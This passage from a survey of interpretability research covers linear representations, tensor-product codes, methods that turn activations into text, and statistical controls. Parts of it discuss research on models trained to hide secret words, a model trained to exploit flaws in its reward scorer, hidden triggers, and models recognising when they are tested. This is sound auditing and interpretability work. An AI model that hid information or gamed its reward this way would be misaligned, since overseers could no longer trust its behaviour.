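where dᵢ is the direction for concept i and xᵢ is how strongly the input expresses that concept.

A probe reads a concept from its direction, steering adds the direction to change the concept, and concept erasure removes the component along it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how reading and changing a concept are related. They considered a language model's last layer, where the probability of the next word y is proportional to exp(h · γ(y)) and γ(y) is that word's output vector. Suppose that "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman" and all similar pairs differ by positive multiples of one vector, γ_W. Then

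log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · [γ(queen) − γ(king)] = α (h · γ_W),

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The vector γ_W is therefore a probe for gender that works for every pair.

A good steering vector also has to leave other concepts unchanged, and steering along the probe's direction may change them. Suppose the probe for female over male is (1, 0), the probe for French over English is (1, 1), and the activation is (2, 3).

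| Operation | New activation | Log odds, female | Log odds, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3) | 2 | 5 |
| Steer by adding (1, 0) | (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| Steer by adding (1, −1) | (3, 2) | 3 | 5 |
| Erase gender along (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Erase gender along (1, −1) | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 |

Only (1, −1) changes gender without changing language. Park and colleagues proved that the probe and the steering vector become the same vector under a "causal inner product", a way of measuring angles that puts concepts that can vary independently at right angles. Ordinary angles are arbitrary here because training depends only on the products h · γ(y). Stretching h and shrinking γ to match would not change any prediction. In practice, Park and colleagues multiplied γ_W by the inverse covariance matrix of the output vectors to get the steering vector.

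They tested this on a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of 27 concepts, word pairs shared a direction much more closely than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. After "Long live the", adding the gender vector made "queen" the most probable next word instead of "king".

They also found that unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles, as the theory predicts. But the LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objected that such patterns appear "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the right angles are weak evidence for the theory. The steering results, however, don't depend on them.

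### What the word "linear" leaves unspecified

Park and colleagues' proofs cover only the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and that nobody has fully explained why. Researchers who cite the proofs to justify a method at a middle layer are relying on a result that does not apply there.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims. A probe and a steering vector are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they change differently when coordinates are rescaled. Doubling the scale of one coordinate doubles the steering vector's entry for it, while the probe's entry must halve to give the same reading. Using one as the other therefore requires an extra assumption about geometry.

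Their main example is a study of how language models refuse harmful requests, in which Arditi and others estimated one vector, added it to activations at full length, and separately removed each activation's component along it. Both interventions worked, which Arditi and others took as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues object that the vector's length matters when adding it but not when removing it, so the combined conclusion is stronger than either experiment supports. The correction is modest, since a vector that works both ways is still useful. But the distinction between reading activations and changing them matters in practice. In AxBench, for example, linear probes were good at detecting concepts but poor at steering.

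### Circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature "irreducible" if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, do not form an irreducible feature if they vary independently, because each can have its own direction.

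"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped similar entries in sparse autoencoder dictionaries and inspected the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months. To test whether the models use these circles, the researchers asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday questions right despite having the circles, so finding a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

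Mistral's activations for "very early on Monday" shifted slightly towards Sunday, and Engels and colleagues took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested that interpretation, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Times of day moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step off the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it.

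Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle of days is better understood as seven separate states, though they do not call the circular arrangement spurious. Days may be an unusually favourable case for finding separate states because there are only seven. The result is mainly a warning against drawing a smooth curve through a few points and assuming that the positions between them are meaningful.

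### Storage by magnitude

A more serious counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single list of activations. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. They first used a form of distributed alignment search to look for a separate subspace for each position, then looked for subspaces holding pairs of neighbouring symbols. Neither search worked on the smallest networks, although these networks repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

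The networks' internal gates suggested another possibility, which the researchers called an "onion" representation. Each position has its own scale, much as decimal places do. On this scheme, the sequence 2, 1, 7 could be the single number

2 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.01 = 2.17.

Changing the middle item from 1 to 5 means adding (5 − 1) × 0.1, which gives 2.57. But no direction isolates the middle item, because all three items lie along the same line. The researchers learned the scale for each position and made the corresponding changes in the real networks. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the intended sequence.

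| Number of activations | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The result shows that training can find a non-linear code when space is limited, but not that large language models store text this way, because the larger networks did have a linear subspace for each position. The linear test was still of some use, since its score of zero led the researchers to look for another explanation, whereas the false successes in causal abstraction gave no sign that anything was wrong.

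### Whether the hypothesis can still be refuted

These counterexamples refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions. They can't refute the weak version, that networks represent some features this way, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question is not one of them. A third version allows a feature to occupy a multidimensional subspace. It accommodates the circles, as Engels and colleagues accept, but not the onions.

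Redefining a feature can be an evasion, but it can also lead to a discovery. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The model had a linear code for the board, but researchers had been looking for the color of each piece instead of whose piece it was.

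To make the hypothesis refutable, Lee and colleagues propose fixing the model, the layer, the feature f and the dataset in advance. The feature is linearly represented if there are weights W and a constant b such that

E[ loss(Wh + b, f(x)) ] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the dataset and ε is the largest acceptable error. Whether the model uses the feature is a separate claim, which requires an intervention.

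This seems right, but it reduces a general theory to a long list of local claims. A rule that predicts which features will be linear would restore some generality. Lee and colleagues report a candidate from Merullo and others, who found linear codes for relations whose terms often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. In theory, capacity is less likely to decide which features are linear. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if a network both stores them and reads them out linearly. This result shows what is possible, but the small GRUs show that training may find something else.

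Researchers could drop the assumption that networks store information linearly, but if the maps used to align an algorithm with a network are unrestricted, almost any algorithm fits. A richer hypothesis therefore has to add structure while still restricting those maps.

### Binding content to roles

A plain sum of concepts also doesn't record their order. If f₂, f₁ and f₇ are the vectors for the numbers 2, 1 and 7, then f₂ + f₁ + f₇ represents both the sequence 2, 1, 7 and the sequence 2, 7, 1. Giving every combination of number and position its own unrelated vector would solve this, but the account then wouldn't capture what a 7 in second place has in common with a 7 in third.

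Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in the late 1980s, build each combination from two parts. A filler is a piece of content, such as the number 7, and a role is its place in the structure. The code for the sequence is

f₂ ⊗ r₁ + f₁ ⊗ r₂ + f₇ ⊗ r₃,

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are vectors for the positions and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other.

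As a small example, suppose each filler is the number itself and the roles are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The sequence 2, 1, 7 becomes (3, 8, 7), and 2, 7, 1 becomes (9, 8, 1). The dot product with (0, 1, −1) recovers the second item, because it gives 1 for the second role and 0 for the others. The results are 8 − 7 = 1 and 8 − 1 = 7. This step, called unbinding, recovers each filler exactly whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

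### Rebuilding four methods

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that neural networks in general use such codes. They trained an encoder to approximate a frozen network's activation as

h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b,

where fᵢ is now the filler in role i, W is a matrix applied to the flattened product, and the encoder learns W, b and all the vectors. The researchers specified by hand which filler goes with which role.

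The first test used small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six-number sequences. When the approximation replaced the real activation, the networks still produced the correct sequence 99.97% of the time. The second test used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For three models designed to summarise sentences as vectors, the approximation explained 90% to 94% of the variance in their activations. For three language models, it explained only 64% to 74% at the final full stop.

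Zhang and McCoy then derived four interpretability methods from the formula and built a version of each from the trained encoder.

| Method | Derivation | Rebuilt version compared with the standard one |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies | Changing 1 to 5 in second place always adds the same vector | As accurate or better |
| Linear probes | Undo W, unbind a role and find the closest filler | 99.7% against 99.9% for subjects in Qwen3-8B; 89.6% against 99.3% in ModernBERT |
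| Sparse autoencoders | Assign one feature to each pair of filler and role | Average R² of 0.96 against 0.98 |
| Activation patching | Add the difference between two subjects, bound to the subject role | Correlation of at least 0.9998 between effects |

The rebuilt probes also reproduced some failures. For a GRU that reverses sequences, a trained probe identified the first number only 58.7% of the time, and the rebuilt one 57.3%. Tensor products can describe such cases because their roles need not be independent. The onion code, for instance, is a tensor product whose roles are the single numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so no linear probe can unbind it. The two probes agreed less closely for an LSTM, another recurrent network, where the rebuilt probe scored 75.6% and the trained one 65.9%. Training had evidently failed to find a better linear probe, so the trained probe's score made the code look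 less linear than it was.

### What the rebuilt methods are evidence for

If one approximation can produce all four methods, their successes are not four independent discoveries about a network. This is the kind of unification Friedman had in mind.

But most of the derivations need only part of the hypothesis. The analogy works because the unchanged terms cancel, and they would also cancel if each number-position pair had its own arbitrary vector. The encoder can fit such arbitrary vectors too, because 64 dimensions for 20 numbers and another 64 for a handful of positions are enough for W to map each pair to any vector. A good fit therefore supports the claim that the network adds up one vector per pair, but doesn't show that it builds each vector from a shared filler and a shared role.

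A smaller experiment in the appendix is better evidence for binding. Zhang and McCoy removed certain pairs from the training data, such as the number 7 in second place, and tested the encoder on sequences that contained them. A list of arbitrary vectors would have no entry for these pairs. Substitution accuracy still averaged 94%, with a low of 82% for a GRU that copies. For the sentence-embedding models, R² averaged 0.95 on sentences with unseen noun-role pairs.

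The fixed formats make the roles ambiguous. In a six-item sequence, "first" and "sixth from the end" are the same position. In the test sentences, the subject is always the second word, so the encoder's "subject" role could be a grammatical role or a position. Zhang and McCoy chose these formats so they would know what information to expect, and they leave more varied structures to future work. They also have no principled explanation for why undoing W works, though the probes and autoencoders depend on it. In the recurrent networks, undoing W means recovering 4,096 numbers from as few as 256.

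The approximation misses 26% to 36% of the variance in language models, and this gap is harder to dismiss. Only three words change from sentence to sentence, so the activation depends entirely on those words. If an encoder fits each word's separate contribution as well as possible, it can miss only the effects of combining words, such as a verb changing how strongly the model represents its subject. Some of the gap may instead come from imperfect training.

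The near-perfect patching result does not show that this missing part is unimportant, because the rebuilt patch starts from a real activation and adds only the predicted difference between two subjects. Everything the approximation missed in that activation stays in place. The same is true of the rebuilt analogies. Replacing the whole activation with the approximation would be a stricter test, but Zhang and McCoy report it only for the small recurrent networks. Until someone runs it on language models, a high average R² or patching score cannot rule out that the missing part determines what the model does on particular sentences.

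## Patchscopes and later methods that turn activations into text

Probes and tensor product codes can find only information that a researcher thought to look for. Language models already turn activations into words whenever they produce output, so researchers have also tried using the models to describe activations in open-ended text. The simplest methods use only a model's last step.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

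At its final layer, a language model gets its logits by multiplying the activation h by a matrix W_U. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W_U h),

where softmax converts logits into probabilities. The result is an estimate of what the model would predict if it stopped there.

The estimate can be wrong if earlier layers arrange information differently. Suppose W_U takes the logit for "Paris" from the first coordinate and the logit for "Rome" from the second. A middle layer holds (1, 3), and later layers swap the coordinates to give (3, 1). The model answers "Paris", but the logit lens at the middle layer gives "Rome". The tuned lens corrects for this by training a matrix A and a vector b for each layer and applying W_U to Ah + b. In this example, training would make A swap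 the coordinates.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on two model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one passage, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. The features that most influenced the tuned lens also influenced the model's output, which is some evidence that the lens and the model rely on the same information.

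### One procedure with different settings

Both lenses insert an activation into the end of a model's calculation and read the output. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, generalised this to any point in any run. The source is an activation h from prompt S, position i, model M and layer ℓ. A second run has its own prompt T, position i*, model M* and layer ℓ*. The method replaces the activation there,

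h*(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ)),

and lets the second run continue. The function f can leave the activation unchanged or translate it into another model's coordinates. M* can be the same model as M, and is called the reader below.

| Method | f | Where the activation goes | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | No change | Final layer | Makes no difference |
| Tuned lens | Trained linear map plus a constant | Final layer | Makes no difference |
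| Future Lens, which predicts several tokens ahead | Trained linear map | Same layer | Fixed or learned |
| Causal tracing, a form of activation patching | No change | Same layer | The source prompt with noise added |
| Token identity (new) | No change | Same layer | Examples of repeated tokens |
| Feature extraction (new) | No change | Any layer | For example, "The largest city in x" |
| Entity description (new) | No change | Same layer | Names followed by descriptions |

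Probes have no setting in this scheme, although the new methods compete with them.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues studied how Vicuna 13B resolves a name to the person it refers to. They ran the model on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and took the activation at the last token. A second prompt listed names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ended with the placeholder "x". They replaced the activation at "x" with the one from the first prompt and let the model write a description. Activations from layers 1 and 2 produced "Country in the United Kingdom". The layer 5 activation produced a description of a title given to the Prince of Wales's wife, and the layer 6 activation produced a description of Diana herself, with her dates and her humanitarian work.

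The sequence suggests that the model gradually combines "Wales" with the words before it. It doesn't show that the layer 6 activation contains Diana's dates. The activation might only identify her, and the model reading it could supply the dates from its own weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledged that computation after the insertion can add information. They also found cases where the output came from the second prompt. For example, activations for "Paris Hilton" from layer 7 onwards led the model to write about "x" as a placeholder.

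From layer 10 upwards, the new token identity prompt predicted the model's next token better than either lens in all four models tested. The new feature extraction prompt was significantly more accurate than a linear probe on six of twelve kinds of fact and significantly less accurate on one. Its accuracy in identifying companies' chief executives was 48%, compared with 5% for the probe.

The scoring favoured the new method, however. Its answer counted as correct if it appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of ℓ*, while the probe had one guess and often few training examples. The test included only facts that GPT-J could already complete from text. Because GPT-J was also used to decode the activations, an activation that merely identified the company could be enough for it to produce the answer.

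The framework also led Ghandeharioun and colleagues to propose using a larger model as the reader, and moving activations within a prompt to repair reasoning. Moving activations raised accuracy from 20% to 50% on 46 two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic. They presented this as a proof of concept, since they knew each question's structure and counted a question as correct if the repair worked at any pair of layers.

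### LatentQA and the text-only baseline

In 2024 Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains the reader model to interpret inserted activations, something an untrained reader has never had to do. They gave a model a system prompt (instructions that come before a conversation) telling it, for example, to act like a pirate. They recorded its activations and trained a copy of the model to answer questions about them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They knew the correct answers from the system prompt and used them as the training signal.

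Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether such answers reveal anything that people could not learn from the input. They reran both methods on six of the types of fact used to evaluate them, such as countries' currencies. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, with no activations.

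| Model | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average, so high scores on these tests are not evidence that a reader has found anything beyond the input. A reader could succeed by text inversion, which means recovering the input from its activations and answering from that. To test whether this is feasible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct text from activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction alone. Using activations from layer 15, this matched or beat the LatentQA reader on four of the six kinds of fact, but did worse on athletes' sports and positions.

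Their PersonaQA test separates the two models' knowledge. They trained only the source model on biographies of invented people, then asked the reader model about those people. In one version, a person's attributes fitted their name, so the reader could guess the person's country from the name. In a second, they shuffled the attributes, and in a third they invented both the people and the attributes. The table gives accuracy for country of origin.

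| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the readers received activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, their answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. This is strong evidence that the readers inferred the attributes from the names.

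Li and colleagues also reversed the test by training the reader, but not the source model, on facts about the invented people. A faithful reader should have scored zero. The LatentQA reader scored between 12% and 45%, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because the reader had learned at most ten possible answers for each attribute.

The zeros in the table are harder to interpret because a reader cannot recover a fact that is missing from the activations. In a later version with more data, a linear probe for the invented attributes averaged only about 25%. The readers failed to recover the facts, but it is unclear how much of that information the activations contained.

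### How the shared formula affected the search for this failure

The logit lens can add little information to its output because it applies one fixed matrix. The feature extraction prompt passes the activation through many layers of a model that has learned the names of chief executives and could supply them itself. In the Patchscopes formula, this difference is just a change of target layer ℓ* and target prompt T. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' comparison table rated methods on how expressive they were, whether they needed training data and how well they worked across layers. It counted expressiveness as an advantage and had no column for information the interpreting model might add. Presenting the new methods as better versions of the logit lens therefore probably made it harder to notice when an answer came from that model rather than the activation.

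The notation did make the failure easier to test, because it has separate terms for the source model and the reader, and PersonaQA works by giving the two different knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had stated the risk in 2024, but no one could detect it from their scores, and the critique that measured it came about 20 months later. Researchers could have run the text-only baseline immediately, especially because language-processing researchers had warned since 2019 that a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

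### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on about a million examples. They combined the LatentQA data with yes-or-no questions about texts and a task that needs no human labels, predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. Each activation v is rescaled and added to the reader's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

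One test used models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task where models follow hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Simple black-box methods, such as making the model continue from "The secret is", were still better on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

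Karvonen and colleagues answered the text-inversion objection with their own version of shuffled PersonaQA. The prompt contained only a name, and the oracle came from a copy of the model that had never learned the biographies. Accuracy was about 5% for an untrained reader, about 14% for oracles of open models, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but neither the prompt nor the reader's own knowledge can easily explain the improvement. The result shows that an oracle can read some privileged information, though not that any particular answer is reliable.

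In March 2026 Arya Jakkli and colleagues reported that the oracles often invented details or gave vague answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers in a test on safety tasks were too generic to check.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, accepted much of this criticism. They split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer new questions about the second part using activations from the first. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. With this and other changes, the score on their new benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

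They also found that one apparent failure came from the scoring. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle's accuracy was 50% because it nearly always answered "No". But its relative probabilities for "Yes" and "No" ranked a positive case above a negative one 83% of the time. Another task was to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle did better with activations from 50 tokens than the model itself did with the full text. Earlier readers had failed to beat this kind of baseline.

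To reduce invented answers, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the items. Agreement filters out random guesses, but a reader model that answers from its training rather than from the activation could give the same wrong answer ten times.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

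A question also gives the reader a hint about what to say. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) argues that question-driven training mixes reading an activation with answering from prior knowledge. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026, do not need questions or known answers:

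1. A language model called the verbaliser receives one activation h and writes a description z.
2. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only z and produces an estimate ĥ.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for a small error ‖h − ĥ‖², while the reconstructor learns to reduce the same error.

The main score is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

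This objective doesn't require z to be readable, so both models start by learning from summaries written by Claude, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that this introduces unknown biases. They found little sign of a hidden code in the descriptions, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly.

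The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something the model used. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, the model was rewarded for even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. The second result is more convincing because the edit did not contain the new answer.

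Reconstruction does not stop the descriptions from making false claims about the input. They did so at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean history, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. Such a claim could still help the reconstructor because it points to the right subject, and deleting false but related claims did harm reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. Broad themes were more accurate than details, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. These checks cover claims about the text, which people can verify by reading it, but claims about what the model was thinking are harder to check.

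The reader's own knowledge is also relevant to Anthropic's main auditing test. Researchers had used documents about an invented Oxford study to train a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. Auditing agents with an autoencoder could find the cause of this behaviour without access to the training data, sometimes because a description named the study. But the verbaliser was initialised from the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it does matter for a claim that the model was thinking about the study when it produced a particular answer.

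### Newer controls

Later tests apply a verbaliser to a model with a secret that the verbaliser cannot have learned in training. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used verbalisers trained on four original models to read the activations of twelve versions fine-tuned to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, although the verbalisers might have worked it out if the text contained hints. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's before verbalising the difference, and recovered most of the secret words.

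Another control keeps the possible answers fixed and swaps the source activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses this to test whether a method's ranking of concepts depends on the activation. If the ranking stayed the same after the swap, it would have to come from something other than the activation.

As Barez and colleagues point out, even a reading that passes these controls may, like a probe's, reveal information that the model does not use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar distinction about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Descriptions from Anthropic's autoencoder mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and usually less often when researchers made the prompts more realistic. This shows that some internal state tracks the difference, but it does not show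 what the model believes or how that affects its behaviour.

These methods can also miss information that is present in an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts, and distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model could similarly contain a hidden trigger that it cannot describe, even if other methods can detect it. A description that mentions nothing dangerous is therefore weak evidence that the activation contains nothing dangerous.

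## Common statistical and reporting rules for interpretability claims

Researchers have tested saliency maps on networks with random weights, compared circuits with random sets of edges, and checked activation readers against a model that saw only the text. These controls are similar, but each research community developed its own, often after the method had become popular. Several recent proposals would require everyone to use such controls. Researchers could then keep their different methods while sharing a standard of evidence.

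### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests on pure noise produce about 50 false findings.

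*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights, which had learned nothing about films or language. When it processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

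Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations. Other false findings are harder to remove, because even a random network's activations depend on the words it reads, so a probe can do much better than guessing. The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

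If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. In a test with 100 random networks, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at detecting sentiment, but no layer significantly beat the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already available from the words themselves and the test measures what training added.

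### Questions, explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes a general framework, in which an explanation is a simplified stand-in for the network. A good explanation gives the same answers as the network to the questions a researcher cares about. Three choices define the task: a distribution μ over questions, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure D of the error in an answer. The total error of an explanation e is

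L(e) = E[ D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ],

where E averages over questions q drawn from μ. Familiar scores correspond to particular choices.

| Score | Questions | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which label goes with these activations? | Linear classifiers | Classification error |
| Circuit faithfulness | What does the network output once everything outside the circuit is ablated? | Subnetworks | Difference between output probabilities |
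| Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) | What does the network output after a swap of activations, with all swaps equally likely? | Alignments between an algorithm and the network | 0 for a correct prediction, 1 for a wrong one |

IIA equals 1 − L. If an algorithm predicts the wrong output for 12 of 100 swaps, L is 0.12 and IIA is 0.88.

Writing claims this way makes a common mistake easier to spot. Probe accuracy involves no questions about interventions, so it cannot support a claim that the network uses the information. Researchers can still choose questions that favour their explanation, but they are expected to report that choice, along with the remaining error, a measure of uncertainty, and a comparison with suitable null models. SHAP's theorem assumes that users have already chosen how to remove a feature, whereas in this framework the equivalent choices are part of the result.

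### When several explanations fit

A task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for an exhaustive search to test whether common interpretability criteria meet this standard. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

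They first searched for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and on average there were about 536 consistent ways to read each one's neurons as logic gates. They then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for them in the network. This produced 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including matches for both algorithms.

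Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These totals probably exaggerate the variety, since the search counted every working subnetwork and some may differ by only one or two connections. The finding that two different algorithms both fit perfectly does not depend on the count. It is less clear how far the results apply to language models, but Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

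*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1, two neurons A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Testing a circuit means setting the neurons outside it to 0.

| Proposed circuit | Ordinary inputs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Correct | Correct | Wrong when X is 0 |
| B alone | Correct | Wrong when X is 0 | Correct |
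| A and B | Correct | Correct | Correct |

All three circuits perform perfectly on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because it leaves A and B tied and rejects the only complete circuit. Interventions on single neurons distinguish the circuits here, but only because the example is simple enough for us to see which interventions to try. In a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts. For instance, GPT-2's backup name movers became important only after researchers removed the main ones.

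When more than one explanation fits, a researcher who wants to know how the network computes its answer should report all of them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that any explanation that works may be enough for someone who wants to predict or control the output.

### Better methods or better statistics

Some researchers blame these failures on particular methods and expect better ones to fix them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many fixes so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced one case at a time. This reply works well for probes, but not for every fix. CEAP reduced the variation between circuits by correcting how an earlier method multiplied its terms, and Matryoshka autoencoders separated concepts better through a different design. A significance test can show that a score means little, but researchers still have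 to work out what is wrong with the method.

Others object that a network has a real mechanism and that researchers should try to find it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour. It calls an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's, which is a stricter test than matching its outputs. The two positions are compatible, since a researcher looking for the true mechanism also needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

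In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) would choose the most concise explanation among those that are faithful enough. Conciseness alone cannot break the tie between A and B. But to meet their standard of faithfulness, an explanation must also reproduce what each component it covers does, so a complete explanation would have to include both neurons.

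The statistical framework is not meant for exploratory work, for studies of what people understand, or for systems without a fixed distribution of inputs. The exemption for exploratory work would cover using sparse autoencoders to find leads, but not claims based on those leads.

### The case for foundations first

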